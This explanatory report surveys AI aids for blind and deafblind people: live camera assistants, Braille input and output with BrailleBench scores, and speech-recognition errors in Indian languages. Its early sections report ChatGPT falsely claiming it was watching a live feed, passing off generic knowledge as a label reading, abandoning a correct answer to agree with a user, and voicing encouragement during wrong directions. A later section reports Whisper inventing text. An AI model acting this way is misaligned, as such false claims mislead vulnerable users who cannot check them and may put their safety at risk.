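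One man told ChatGPT he would rotate a spice bottle and asked it to say when the main label became readable. It agreed, then stayed silent while he turned the bottle all the way round. He reasonably guessed that it couldn't read the label, but it would probably have stayed silent even with the label in full view. When another man told ChatGPT he suspected it wasn't watching continuously, it replied that it could see the feed in real time and describe things as he moved. He then panned the camera around and heard nothing. A woman asked ChatGPT 18 times whether it could see the umbrella she was looking for before she found it.

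Newer systems still rarely speak unprompted. *EgoVoice* (2026) tested live models on physical tasks during which people mostly don't talk. Gemini Live spoke an average of 0.25 times per session, even with its proactive speech setting switched on, and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 spoke 0.79 times. MiniCPM-o 4.5, an open model, spoke 4.85 times, so live models can speak more often. The test wasn't about blind users, and the counts don't show whether the remarks were useful.

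When the camera didn't show the answer, ChatGPT often answered from general knowledge. One of Chang and colleagues' participants held up two seasoning bottles with the ingredients facing away from the camera and asked what was in them. ChatGPT listed what such seasonings usually contain. When she asked it to check the label, it repeated much the same list and then asked whether she could read the label herself. A sighted helper would have asked her to turn the bottle. Another participant asked about the calories in cartons of juice and was told that juice usually has 150 to 170 per serving, but the cartons in the test had 100, 100 and 35.

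ChatGPT also dropped a correct answer when a user questioned it. It correctly told a woman that both her spray bottles were ruby grapefruit. When she asked whether they might be peppermint citrus, it agreed and told her that was on the label. People who check an answer by asking again, as some in the previous section did, can therefore lead a live assistant to make an error.

Participants still found uses for it. A woman with some sight in one eye told ChatGPT that she couldn't see the glass doors it was directing her to, and it told her to head for the bright area. She reached the entrance by following the light and listening for people coming in. Others liked not having to take photographs, and one found it smoother than a video call with a person. Professional sighted help can also be expensive. Aira, for example, cost about $65 a month when Chang's team wrote.

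The Cornell team that ran the diary study wanted assistants to refer users to a person when they can't help. ChatGPT sometimes did this, for example by suggesting that a participant ask someone nearby, but she thought a blind person might feel dismissed by that. Users would probably accept a referral more readily if the assistant had first tried to get a better view.

### Long answers to short questions

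Apps that describe photographs, by contrast, tend to give long answers. *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles to understand* (Mirchandani, October 2026) reported on a University of Maryland study in which Be My AI often gave blind users lengthy answers instead of the detail they needed. This appears to be *Say It My Way*, the study of 11 blind people from the previous section, which also collected 55 conversations in the lab.

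In a typical daily-life conversation, the participant used 10 words in total and Be My AI used 160. In the lab, the figures were 20 and 242. At 160 words a minute, Be My AI's replies in the daily-life conversation take a minute to hear, and a listener can't skim them for an expiry date. Many blind people set their screen readers much faster, which shortens the wait but leaves just as much to remember.

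The app's design caused part of the problem. Be My AI described each new photograph before users could ask anything, and they couldn't send a question with the first picture. Six of the 11 users considered this a critical limitation. One woman looking for her keys had to sit through a description of everything else in the picture. Another wanted to ask, before photographing a product, how much protein it contained.

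In 286 of the 363 conversations from daily life, participants still got what they needed after a few exchanges. Another 24 lasted about ten rounds or more, with mixed results. One woman took ten rounds to find the ranch dressing in her fridge.

### Ways to steer the answer

The Maryland researchers taught participants five ways to shape Be My AI's responses, and participants worked out others themselves, including the last one in the table.

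| Technique | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| One-word feedback | "Helpful" | Ten tried it in the lab, but six didn't care for it, partly because it doesn't specify what was helpful |
| Asking for more or less detail | "Less details" | Six used it in daily life, mainly to get shorter answers |
| Stating a purpose | Mentioning a low-carb diet before asking whether a food is suitable | Nine tried it in the lab, and two who had doubted it later named it a favourite |
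| Giving a reason | Asking about cups of liquid near the soup, so as not to spill them | The hardest to grasp; five tried it in the lab |
| Describing the object | Mentioning that the sanitiser has a blue cap | Ten liked it in the lab, but it appeared in under 7% of conversations in daily life |
| Splitting up the question | Asking which shelf, how far along it, and whether anything is in front | Nine did this, and eight preferred it, although it took longer |

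Participants rarely described objects because they often didn't know what their own things looked like. One woman, for example, couldn't describe her keyring. Participants mostly asked questions, and one who used none of the techniques in daily life compared it to googling something. Be My AI forgot every preference when a conversation ended, so a user who wanted colours named in fine shades had to ask for that each time.

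Participants used these techniques to steer the app in 34% of conversations in unfamiliar places, compared with 55% in familiar ones, and in 46% of conversations when they were in a hurry, compared with 54% when they weren't. They steered it less in the situations where a short, relevant answer would probably have helped most. An assistant that remembered a few preferences would need less steering.

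Users sometimes got better help by telling the assistant they were blind. Be My AI tended to give positions within the picture, such as "top left of the image", which mean little to someone who can't see the picture. When one participant explained that she was blind and needed to know which objects were around the one she wanted, the app described those. Others wanted directions relative to their own hand. Chang's participants also told ChatGPT they were blind, but it mostly kept asking them to look at things.

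Several people also wanted an overview first, with details if they asked for them. A participant who photographed a large restaurant menu found that Be My AI kept leaving sections out. She suggested that it first list the sections, such as starters and desserts, and then ask which one she wanted. This would also have helped her notice missing sections, because she could have compared what she heard with the list.

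### What a short answer can leave out

One participant in *Say It My Way* wanted a "hurry" button for when he was getting ready to go out. He would have been content for the app to tell him that there was no stain and he was good to go. ChatGPT gave Laura almost exactly that answer about the blanket. Such a short answer sounds the same whether the app has examined the whole shirt or only the front. "No stain on the front, but the back isn't in view" takes about two seconds longer to say and would prompt him to turn the shirt round.

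Another participant repeatedly told Be My AI to describe only one thing and nothing around it. That suits someone looking for a soup box on a shelf, but an assistant that follows the instruction literally won't mention a cup of hot tea in front of the box. Other participants wanted to hear about hazards near the thing they were reaching for. Users can ask for a missing detail such as the box's colour, but they won't ask about a cup they don't know is there. An assistant could therefore shorten almost everything except hazards and the limits of what it has seen.

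No figures show how often shorter answers leave out warnings. *Say It My Way* records what people wanted from shorter answers but doesn't count the warnings they left out. Listeners can miss a warning in a long answer too, because people often stop the speech once they have heard what they wanted. If an assistant reads out a dose and then adds that the bottom of the label was cut off, the listener may already have put the phone down. Mentioning the cut-off label first would avoid this.

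In Chang's study, ChatGPT's video mode displayed a warning not to rely on it for live navigation or for decisions about health or safety, but never spoke it. The message disappeared quickly, and screen readers couldn't read it. Participants heard encouragement such as "You're almost there!", sometimes while they were following wrong directions. One woman pointed out that the assistant could tell someone to keep going when they were about to step off an edge.

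### Camera guidance in current products

Be My AI gave generic advice on taking better pictures, such as lighting the room well, holding the camera steady or adjusting the angle. The usual problem was that the object was out of focus or partly out of the frame. One of the Maryland participants wanted the short cues that an iPhone gives for ordinary photographs, such as "tilt left" and "centered".

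Google's *4 new AI-powered Pixel and Android accessibility updates* (2024) describes Guided Frame, a Pixel camera feature that gives similar cues. It tells users to tilt their face up or down or to pan left or right, then takes the picture automatically. According to Google's *Use accessibility features with your Camera app*, it works on the Pixel 6 and later models and signals when the subject is in view. That helps with a selfie, but a medicine box can be in the middle of the frame with its dose facing away from the camera.

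Guided Vision, which Google began adding to Gemini Live on 1 October 2026, is closer to what Laura needed. According to Keverenge's *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility* (2026), it describes aloud what the camera shows, answers questions, and asks the user to pan right, tilt down or step back when it needs a better view. It runs on phones with Android 9 or newer. An earlier article from Android Authority suggested using it to read a menu in a dim restaurant or the small print on a food label. InternetUA's *Google запустила в Gemini Live функцію для голосового опису побаченого через камеру* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on coverage in The Verge, adds that Google warns against using it to get around, detect obstacles or replace a cane.

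All of this is Google's account of its own product. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published independent test of Guided Vision with blind users. *EgoVoice* tested the developer version of Gemini Live, running an older model, so its results can't show whether Guided Vision speaks at the right moment. In that test, the model received one picture a second. If Guided Vision works the same way, the model might never receive a picture of a label that the user sweeps the camera past in half a second.

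With the chocolate bar, ChatGPT replied to a question by asking for a camera move, which is the easier part. Morgan also kept watching after asking for a move, and told Laura when her hand was in the right place. A fair test would give blind people bottles with the expiry date on the far side and record how many moves they needed, whether the app told them to stop when the date came into view, and how often it read out a date it couldn't see.

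An assistant that speaks unprompted can also make it harder for blind people to hear traffic and other people. Rudaz and colleagues argue that a helper who interrupts is also deciding what deserves attention, and that a blind person has fewer ways to dispute that choice. They leave open whether an assistant should comment on a user's surroundings unasked, and whether a car approaching fast should be an exception.

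Two recent designs give users more control over when the assistant speaks. *InSight* (2026), a navigation app, lets people set how often it speaks on the camera screen. In *Bespoke Visual Assistance* (2026), a study of blind and low-vision people building their own tools with AI coding agents, one participant asked for a tool that would vibrate the phone during a video when something on the screen might be worth knowing about. The participant could then pause the video and ask what it was.

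## Braille as input and output

A deafblind person can't use a voice assistant, but one who reads Braille can type a question and read the answer by touch. Dausch (2026) explains in *Between the Dots*, an article from the US charity Helen Keller Services, that Braille is the main way many blind and deafblind people use a phone or computer. Dausch warns that an app that only speaks shuts these people out, even if its makers designed it for blind users.

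Blind people with good hearing also have reasons to choose Braille. "Fifteen" and "fifty" sound alike in a noisy room, and speech doesn't show whether a name is Steven or Stephen. A Braille reader can feel each letter and digit and reread them. Nobody nearby hears the answer, and the reader can keep listening to a meeting. Typing in Braille also avoids speech recognition errors. In *Perceptions of Blind Adults on Non-Visual Mobile Text Entry* (2024), all ten participants who dictated text had trouble with these errors, which they blamed on background noise, accents, unusual words or their own coughs. Only one participant relied mainly on Braille Screen Input, which turns a phone's touchscreen into a Braille keyboard.

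### Cells and grades

A Braille cell has six dot positions, in two columns of three. Each dot is either raised or flat, which gives 64 patterns, including the empty cell. These have to represent letters, digits, punctuation and mathematical signs, so most patterns have several meanings. For example, a number sign turns the letters a to j that follow it into digits, so "af" becomes 16.

Uncontracted Braille, or Grade 1, spells out every word. Fluent readers mostly use contracted Braille, or Grade 2, which has short forms for common words and groups of letters. The table shows a shortened question from a school arithmetic problem in Unified English Braille, the standard code for ordinary text in the United States, and in Braille ASCII. Braille ASCII assigns a keyboard character to each cell so that an ordinary text file can store Braille.

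| Form | The same question |
|---|---|
| Print | How much does she make every day at the farmers' market? |
| Grade 1, dots | ⠠⠓⠕⠺ ⠍⠥⠉⠓ ⠙⠕⠑⠎ ⠎⠓⠑ ⠍⠁⠅⠑ ⠑⠧⠑⠗⠽ ⠙⠁⠽ ⠁⠞ ⠞⠓⠑ ⠋⠁⠗⠍⠑⠗⠎⠄ ⠍⠁⠗⠅⠑⠞⠦ |
| Grade 1, Braille ASCII | `,how much does she make every day at the farmers' market8` |
| Grade 2, dots | ⠠⠓⠪ ⠍⠡ ⠙⠕⠑⠎ ⠩⠑ ⠍⠁⠅⠑ ⠑ ⠐⠙ ⠁⠞ ⠮ ⠋⠜⠍⠻⠎⠄ ⠍⠜⠅⠑⠞⠦ |
| Grade 2, Braille ASCII | `,h{ m* does %e make e "d at ! f>m}s' m>ket8` |

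Grade 1 needs 57 cells for this question and Grade 2 needs 43. In Grade 2, "the" takes one cell and the letter e on its own means "every". These contractions also make Grade 2 ambiguous. The cell with dots 2 and 5 raised is a colon after a word, "con" at the start of a word and "cc" in the middle of one. Software that reads Grade 2 has to work out the meaning from the neighbouring cells.

### Converting between print and Braille

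Braille users can use a chatbot that can't process Braille. They type on a Braille keyboard, and software translates the cells into print for the model, then translates the model's answer back into Braille. The screen readers NVDA, JAWS and TalkBack do this with liblouis, a free program that follows fixed rules. Apple's VoiceOver offers a choice between liblouis and another translation system. Because a rule-based program makes the same mistake every time, people can find it and correct the rule.

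The most detailed account of these mistakes is the Braille Authority of North America's *Summary of Progress and Remaining Challenges In UEB Electronic Braille Translation* (2026), which a committee updates as it learns of problems. When print is converted to Braille, ordinary letters, numbers and punctuation usually come out right, and the remaining errors in contractions mainly affect names and rare words. VoiceOver often shows an emoji's name in Braille, but other screen readers show nothing the reader can identify.

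Raised numbers are a more serious problem because screen readers don't mark superscripts in Braille. If a chatbot writes a million as 10 with a raised 6, the reader may feel 106. Screen readers that use liblouis on a PC mark the special characters ² and ³ correctly, but no other superscripts.

Converting typed Grade 2 Braille into print is less reliable than converting print into Braille. The Braille Authority of North America considers it mostly reliable on VoiceOver and on devices that use the commercial Duxbury software, but finds the most room for improvement in systems that use liblouis. If a user of such a system types "http://", the colon becomes "cc" and the result is "httpcc//". A chatbot might still interpret this correctly, but a web browser will not correct the error.

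Liblouis can also hide a user's typing errors. At the start of a word, the letters "bl" before a consonant stand for "blind" unless the writer puts a special sign in front. Someone who types the company name Selvas BLV without that sign should get "Selvas BLINDV". Liblouis produces "Selvas BLV" and then shows it on the Braille display without the sign. The committee says such problems make contracted Braille itself seem unreliable, and that to find out what they have typed, users sometimes switch to uncontracted Braille or listen to speech, which a deafblind user can't do.

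In some browser input fields, JAWS accepts only an older computer braille code, which has a different colon and no contractions. A person who knows only Unified English Braille may type a question correctly in that code and send the wrong characters.

### Chat apps on a Braille display

Even when text is converted to Braille correctly, a chat app can make the answer hard to read. Dausch describes someone typing a question about a bill to a customer service agent. A message from the agent briefly replaces the text under the person's fingers. The display then returns to the unfinished question, and the person wonders whether it has already been sent. Dausch advises developers to keep the user's place in the message box and provide a way to jump to the latest message.

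Many web pages announce new messages through live regions, parts of a page whose changes a screen reader reports automatically. A developer can mark an update as "polite", meaning it should wait for a pause. Roselli (2026) found in *Live Region Support* that NVDA, JAWS and Microsoft's Narrator waited before speaking a polite update but put it on the Braille line immediately. VoiceOver on a Mac also interrupted the Braille and lost some of the content. When a page sent an urgent alert, NVDA showed the word "alert" in Braille without the message. Roselli does not use a screen reader daily and tested with on-screen simulations of a Braille display, so real displays may behave differently.

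AI answers are probably harder to read in Braille than messages from a person, because they often arrive in pieces while the user is already reading. Apple's Live Captions, which turns speech into text on an iPhone, had the same problem. Davert, in *iOS 26 Brings More Braille Access with…. Braille Access*, recalls that every new sentence sent the Braille reader back to the beginning of the text. Apple (2025) then announced Braille Access, a set of tools for people with Braille displays that includes a new version of the captions. The reader now stays in place, a full cell at each end of the display signals that more text has arrived, and pressing a button moves to the newest part. Davert, who works at the Helen Keller National Center, says this works extremely well. However, it is a feature of the captions, and other companies' chat apps don't get it automatically.

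The captions can also transcribe the phone's own sound, so a deafblind person might be able to read what a voice assistant says. But Davert found that captions of the phone's sound often stopped within five minutes. The speech recogniser could also get a number wrong after the assistant had spoken it correctly.

Chat companies change their apps often, and blind users discover the effects when something stops working. In *Changes to ChatGPT on MacOS*, a discussion on the AppleVis forum for blind users of Apple products, one person reported in March 2026 that VoiceOver now said only "Response complete" and stayed in the text box, so the user had to find the answer by hand. Another disliked having answers read out automatically. In June, Ozer (2026) reported in *Chat GPT said heading?* that the heading above each reply on the ChatGPT website had disappeared. Users had relied on it to jump between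 replies, the kind of shortcut Dausch recommends. In July, Darren12 reported in *Serious accessibility regressions in ChatGPT with VoiceOver and NVDA* that the button for adding files in the Windows app no longer showed its options.

These are individual complaints, and most concern speech. But Braille displays work through the same screen readers, so a missing heading affects both speech and Braille users. It may slow Braille readers more, since they have to move through the page one short line at a time.

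### Models that read and write Braille themselves

A model could also take Braille as input and produce it as output, without conversion software. *BrailleBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six language models do this. The researchers took 5,570 questions from five existing tests and used the conversion software liblouis to translate each one into Grade 1 and Grade 2 Braille, which human experts then reviewed. No language model wrote any of the Braille, so none of the models had the advantage of being tested on Braille that one of them had produced.

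Each model answered the questions in seven settings. One used only print, and the other six put the question, the answer or both in one of the two grades of Braille. The instructions stayed in English, and the models received no examples and no key to the Braille code. When a model answered in Braille, the researchers converted its answer back to print with liblouis and marked it against the original.

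The table gives the percentage of questions that the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered correctly.

| Test | All print | Grade 1 question, print answer | Grade 2 question, print answer | Print question, Grade 2 answer | Grade 2 both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school arithmetic | 97.3 | 89.8 | 67.9 | 86.0 | 63.5 |
| Competition mathematics (30 problems) | 100.0 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 53.3 | 50.0 |
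| Common-sense questions | 88.6 | 86.9 | 34.6 | 46.5 | 14.4 |
| Questions that combine facts, HotpotQA | 40.0 | 38.8 | 12.0 | 25.3 | 9.4 |
| Questions that combine facts, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 46.7 | 49.5 | 6.9 | 27.3 | 6.5 |

Opus read Grade 1 Braille almost as well as print. It did much worse with Grade 2, the contracted form that fluent readers use, with the largest drop on questions that depend more on words than numbers. A misread contraction can change a name or a relation between two people, and the model then answers a different question.

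In one case, Opus scored slightly higher on questions in Grade 1 Braille (49.5) than on printed ones (46.7), probably because it wrote out its reasoning for 97% of the Braille questions but only 57% of the printed ones. When the researchers told it to reason step by step on the printed questions, its score on them rose to 56.1.

The smaller models did much worse in Braille than in print. On arithmetic, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 96.2 with print questions, 35.6 with Grade 1 Braille questions and 11.7 with Grade 2. The open model Qwen3 32B fell from 94.7 in print to 13.0 in Grade 1 and 7.7 in Grade 2, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 83.9 to 4.6 and 1.4. When Haiku had to write its answers in Braille, it scored 5.0 in Grade 1 and 0.1 in Grade 2.

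To find out where the models went wrong, Zhang and colleagues also asked five of them to transcribe Braille into print. Most could read single letters and words in Grade 1. Opus transcribed numbers correctly 97% of the time, but the other four scored between 10% and 37%. They apparently lost track of the number sign and read the digits as letters. Many people use Braille specifically to get numbers right, so these errors would affect them badly.

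The test was also easier than real use, because a person typing in Braille would write the instructions in Braille too. When the researchers put the instructions in Braille for a sample of 100 arithmetic problems, Opus's score fell from 89 to 73 in Grade 1 and from 63 to 44 in Grade 2. On the competition mathematics in Grade 2, it fell from 76.7 to zero.

### Empty answers, strict marking and file formats

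Many of Opus's failures were blank replies, which counted as wrong. With questions in Grade 2 Braille and answers in print, it left blank 12.1% of the arithmetic problems, 54.7% of the common-sense questions and 71.6% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions. Of the questions it answered, Opus got about 77% right in arithmetic and 76% in common sense. The common-sense figure is much closer to its 88.6% in print, although Opus may have left the hardest questions blank. On 2WikiMultiHopQA it got only about 24% of the answered questions right, so it was also misreading a lot of Braille.

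The limit on the length of answers may have caused some of the blanks. The researchers allowed 1,024 tokens, or word fragments, for every test except the competition mathematics, which had a limit of 4,096. Opus often decoded the Braille in writing before it solved the problem, and its answers to arithmetic questions in Grade 2 Braille were six times as long as its answers to questions in print. A model that reaches the limit while decoding never gets to the answer. But 20% of the replies on the competition mathematics were also blank, despite the higher limit. Zhang and colleagues couldn't see whether the company's safety filters had blocked some replies, and they leave the cause open. Repeating the test with a much higher limit would show how much of the loss comes from running out of tokens.

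Strict marking is a weaker objection because it can't explain the fall in arithmetic, where the marking software compared numerical answers, not wording. It can lower scores on the questions answered in words, where the main results required an exact match with the expected text. In the copying test, Opus copied 40% of Grade 1 sentences perfectly, but 88% if punctuation didn't count. In Grade 2, the figures were 2% and 28%, so it still got most sentences wrong under the looser rule.

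The marking could also be too generous. A lower-case word such as "bank" looks the same in print and in Grade 1 Braille ASCII, so a model that answered in print instead of Braille could still be marked correct. This may partly explain why Haiku scored 75.3 on common-sense questions with Grade 1 answers but only 5.0 on arithmetic, where Braille answers need a number sign.

The models' scores depended on how the Braille was encoded. The main test used Braille ASCII. When Zhang and colleagues sent the same cells as Unicode Braille, the dot characters in the table of grades above, Opus scored zero on every test. Haiku, a weaker model, still got 24% on HotpotQA with Grade 1 questions in Unicode, compared with 36% in Braille ASCII. Opus's zeros therefore seem to reflect refusals or blank replies rather than an inability to read the dots, but the published scores aren't enough to confirm this. Nearly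 every model scored at or near zero when each cell was given as a list of dot numbers.

Adding a list of Braille letters, signs and common contractions before the question helped with some of the simpler material. Haiku's score on Grade 1 arithmetic rose from 34 to 73, and Qwen3 32B's rose from 14 to 47. But Opus's score on Grade 2 arithmetic fell from 63 to 30. The list may have led Opus to decode the text at greater length and run out of space, or a plain list may be little help when the meaning of a cell depends on its position.

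In *Robyn Hughes' Pioneering Journey to Revolutionize Braille Tutoring/Braille Translation*, Hughes, a Braille instructor, says she taught her ChatGPT assistant to read Braille and act as a tutor, starting in June 2025. The article, which she wrote with ChatGPT, is a personal account without test scores. BrailleBench didn't include a ChatGPT model, so it can't confirm or refute her claim. But its results suggest that an assistant could learn something about Grade 1 from explanations in a conversation and still be unreliable in Grade 2.

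For *Teacher, But Also Student* (2025), Zhou, Cassidy and colleagues interviewed 14 educators in the United States who had learned Braille by sight as adults. Five said AI tools translated Braille inaccurately but were good at finding the website that explains a rule. One checked the AI's answers with other Braille users. Another worried that the models had learned from incorrect Braille on the internet. The teachers didn't fully trust rule-based tools either, and one estimated that online translators were right seven or eight times out of ten.

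### Whether a model needs to know Braille

If liblouis can convert a question into print, there seems little reason to ask a model to read the Braille. BrailleBench itself relied on liblouis to produce its questions and help mark the answers. For an English speaker with a screen reader, better conversion rules would probably help more than a model that understands Grade 2. Fixing the "httpcc//" error would help in every app, including those without AI.

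However, some Braille reaches an assistant without passing through a screen reader's converter. Libraries for blind people distribute books as Braille Ready Format files, which use Braille ASCII, and a reader might upload one and ask for a summary. An app could convert the file with liblouis first, but only if its developers had planned for this. A parent or teacher might photograph a blind child's homework, and most of the models that Karamolegkou and colleagues tested couldn't read Braille in a picture. Learners also ask about the Braille code, and a wrong example could teach them a mistake.

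A model could also use context to correct Braille typing errors, as it does with misspelt print. Typists miss dots or add extra ones, and a rule-based converter turns each slip into a different letter or word. However, the model may change a correct but unusual name into a common one.

### Chinese Braille

Rules work much less well for Chinese. Printed Chinese has a character for each syllable, and many characters share a sound. Chinese Braille records the sound, using up to three cells for the consonant, the vowel and the tone. Software can turn characters into Braille by rule, but to turn Braille back into characters it must choose among all the characters with that sound. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) note in *Vision-Braille* that the syllable "yi" corresponds to more than a hundred common characters. They also cite research showing that writers leave out up to 90% of the tones, which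 makes the choice harder.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BrailleLLM*, trained a model to make these choices from context. They started with Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model with no useful knowledge of Braille, and added 1,152 Chinese Braille syllables to its vocabulary. They set each syllable's starting representation to the average of those for printed text with the same sound. These representations roughly captured what each syllable could mean, and the model had to learn which character fitted the sentence. They also added 6,000 common English words in Braille, copying each word's starting representation from its printed form.

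Trained on 10,000 examples, BrailleLLM got 5.4% of the Chinese characters wrong, or about one in 18, compared with 8.7% for the same base model with ordinary training. With 3,000 examples, the rates were 11.8% and 26.6%. The method therefore helps most when Braille training data is scarce, as it usually is.

The errors can be hard to notice because the wrong character often sounds like the right one. In a sentence about Louis Braille losing his sight, the ordinarily trained model wrote the Chinese word for "statement" instead of the similar-sounding word for "going blind". It also read the syllables for "young" as the English word "Nine". BrailleLLM got both right, but in another example both models wrote a character that means "relying on" instead of one that means "and".

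Huang and colleagues also tested translation of English Braille mixed with formulas, scoring from 0 to 100 how closely each translation matched a reference. BrailleLLM scored 89.9, GPT-4 48.1 and Claude 3.5 22.8. The general models had no special training, and all three models are now old, so these figures mainly show how much training on Braille can improve translation.

Wu and colleagues focused on the missing tones. They trained a model first on sentences with every tone marked, then on passages with fewer and fewer tones, down to 10%. On passages with 10% of the tones, it scored 83.3 on a similar scale, against 79.6 for a model trained on such passages from the start. The system is meant to let teachers who don't know Braille mark a blind pupil's homework from a photograph. The dot-recognition program misread about 1% of cells on single-sided paper, but about 15% when dots from the other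 side showed through. Gemini then corrects mix-ups between words that sound alike. This could also remove the pupil's own mistakes, and a teacher who can't read the original wouldn't know.

### Mathematics

A Braille reader can go back over a formula that is hard to follow in speech, but software supports mathematics less well than ordinary text. Many American schools use Nemeth Code, a separate Braille code for mathematics and science, while others use Unified English Braille. According to the Braille Authority, JAWS can now handle both codes in Microsoft Word. VoiceOver can display Nemeth if the page contains proper markup for the formula, but it can't reliably accept typed mathematics outside the calculator in Braille Access. TalkBack had no support for mathematics when the committee last checked.

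AI may help to fill this gap. Groß, Soiffer and Soiffer (2026), in *The Current State of AI for Conversion of Mathematics*, tested commercial and open models on thousands of formulas. The best setup converted 92% correctly in each direction between Nemeth Braille and MathML, the standard way of writing formulas on web pages. Results for Unified English Braille were lower. They conclude that the technology is close to practical use. At 92% accuracy, however, a worksheet of ten formulas would be entirely correct only about 43% of the time if errors were independent, and a blind pupil who receives a wrong formula in well-formed Braille has nothing to compare it with.

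### The cost and length of a display

Most Braille displays show a single line of 12 to 80 cells, according to Dausch, and few people have access to the newer models with several lines. The calculator company Desmos leaves matrices and multi-line addition out of its Braille software for this reason. Tables from a chatbot pose the same problem, since the reader can't feel a column heading and the number beneath it at the same time.

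Displays are also expensive. Roselli (2023), in *JAWS, NVDA, and VoiceOver Braille Viewers*, priced the cheapest model from the maker of JAWS, which has 14 cells, at $1,428. In the United States, the National Library Service lends some readers a Braille e-reader for free, and the National Federation of the Blind's *What's new in iOS 26* says they can connect it to an iPhone and use Braille Access. Borrowers who already have an iPhone therefore avoid the main expense.

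Zhou and colleagues cite estimates that the share of blind students in the United States who can read Braille has fallen from more than half in 1960 to about 10% today. They attribute the fall partly to screen readers and partly to teaching blind children in ordinary classes, where specialist teachers are scarce.

Long answers are a burden for people who do read Braille. In *Say It My Way*, Be My AI used about 160 words in a typical conversation, or roughly 900 characters. On a 14-cell display, that fills at least 64 lines in Grade 1 and perhaps 50 in Grade 2, and the reader has to press a button to reach each one. If the assistant begins by repeating "How many of these tablets should I take?", the reader has to read three or four lines before reaching the dose.

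## Speech recognition errors in a phone enrolment service in India

A caller who can't read has no way to check a speech recogniser's transcript, so she can discover an error only from how the service responds. In India, the chance of an error depends heavily on which language she speaks.

### Error rates by language and speaker

*Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 speech recognition systems on 536 hours of unscripted phone conversation in 15 Indian languages, with 36,691 speakers from nearly every part of the country. Many Indian words have several accepted spellings, and the researchers counted any of them as correct, so their error rates are lower than ordinary word error rates. The table shows the rates for four of the systems, in per cent.

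| Language | Sarvam Audio | Gemini 3 Pro | Indic Conformer | GPT-4o Transcribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 5.0 | 6.0 | 8.2 | 33.9 |
| Marathi | 9.4 | 10.7 | 13.1 | 55.6 |
| Odia | 14.0 | 20.9 | 14.4 | 72.5 |
| Telugu | 18.2 | 21.9 | 23.7 | 69.3 |
| Bhojpuri | 20.9 | 18.4 | 35.4 | 49.0 |
| Maithili | 24.8 | 25.6 | 24.7 | 60.4 |

Sarvam Audio, from an Indian company, made the fewest errors in most languages, but its error rate was five times as high in Maithili as in Hindi. Millions of people in and around Bihar, in northern India, speak Maithili or Bhojpuri. The 2011 census classified Bhojpuri under Hindi, and when a system had no Bhojpuri setting, the researchers set it to Hindi. A phone service that offers Hindi may therefore work badly for many people who count as Hindi speakers in official figures.

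General rankings don't show these differences. The Decoder's *GPT-Transcribe improves on its predecessor but can't catch ElevenLabs, Google or Mistral* reports a ranking in which ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 came first with an error rate of 2.3%. On Bhogale and colleagues' recordings, the same system had an error rate of 7.7% in Hindi and 23.5% in Bhojpuri. Some systems failed completely. GPT-4o mini Transcribe had an error rate of 295.9% in Gujarati, or almost three errors for every word spoken. The rate can exceed 100% because it also counts inserted words.

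Error rates also varied by place, from about 4% in Nainital, a district in the Himalayan foothills, to 44% in Mannarakkat, in Kerala, averaged over the four systems that covered all 15 languages. Rates were highest for people who had moved, such as Chhattisgarhi speakers living in Tamil Nadu, in the far south, for whom they were 55% to 65%.

Sex, age and income made much less difference. The systems did slightly worse with men than with women, and worse with speakers aged 18 to 22 than with those over 45. Utterance length mattered more, and most answers to form questions are short. Amazon's system had an error rate of 18.7% on utterances shorter than two seconds and 10.5% on those longer than five, probably because a short utterance gives the system less context.

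These figures probably overstate how well the systems would work for callers who can't read. The speakers signed up through an online platform and passed a screening task, so probably few of them were unable to read. The researchers also discarded the recordings with the poorest sound.

### Farmers' questions

Chandrashekar, Singh and Pedapudi (2026), in *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts*, tested ten systems on 10,934 recordings of questions that farmers and farm advisers had put to Farmer.Chat, a phone app belonging to Digital Green, which employs all three researchers. The best error rates were 16.2% in Hindi, 33.2% in Telugu and 35.1% in Odia, roughly two to three times the best rates in Bhogale and colleagues' test. Stricter spelling rules explain some of the difference. The conditions were also harder, since the Hindi recordings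 came from Bihar and many recordings had other people talking in the background.

Background talk can greatly increase transcription errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error rate of 53.5% on the Hindi recordings when it transcribed everyone it picked up, but 18.5% when the researchers kept only the main speaker's words. A phone service would have to identify the caller's voice on its own, and the caller might be in a crowded clinic or a one-room house.

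A recogniser that turns *gehun* (wheat) into *gaon* (village) has changed only one word, but the farmer may get advice about the wrong thing. Chandrashekar and colleagues therefore gave words for crops, pests and farming practices four times the weight of ordinary words. By this measure, Google's recogniser fell from first to fifth place in Hindi, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first. The weighting has flaws, because the researchers chose the weights themselves and the measure still penalises harmless changes. One of the most frequent Hindi errors was *makai* for *makka*, which both mean maize.

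The researchers also had GPT-4o assess the best system's transcripts, and it judged that 37% of those in Hindi, 27% in Telugu and 50% in Odia would have led to different advice. Telugu did better than Hindi despite having twice the word error rate, perhaps because the Telugu questions were shorter. Nobody checked GPT-4o's judgements against an expert's, so they are only a rough guide.

### Words that nobody spoke

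A recogniser can also write words when nobody is speaking. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues documented this in OpenAI's Whisper in *Careless Whisper* (2024). In spring 2023 they gave it 13,140 short recordings from interviews, 5,335 of them with people who had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1.4% of the transcripts contained invented text. One person said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper added instructions for softened butter in a mixing bowl. The researchers judged 38% of the inventions harmful because of content such as violence, made-up relatives or false medical details.

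Whisper transcribes speech by predicting likely words from the sound and from the transcript so far. When the sound contains no speech, it can keep predicting words and so invent text. The rate of invented text was 1.7% for people with aphasia and 1.2% for the others, and invented text was more likely in recordings with longer pauses.

By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it still invented text for only 12 of the 187 recordings where it had previously done so. Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable invented text from five other companies' recognisers and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. They based this on the 187 recordings that Whisper had got wrong, so the other systems could still have invented text for different recordings.

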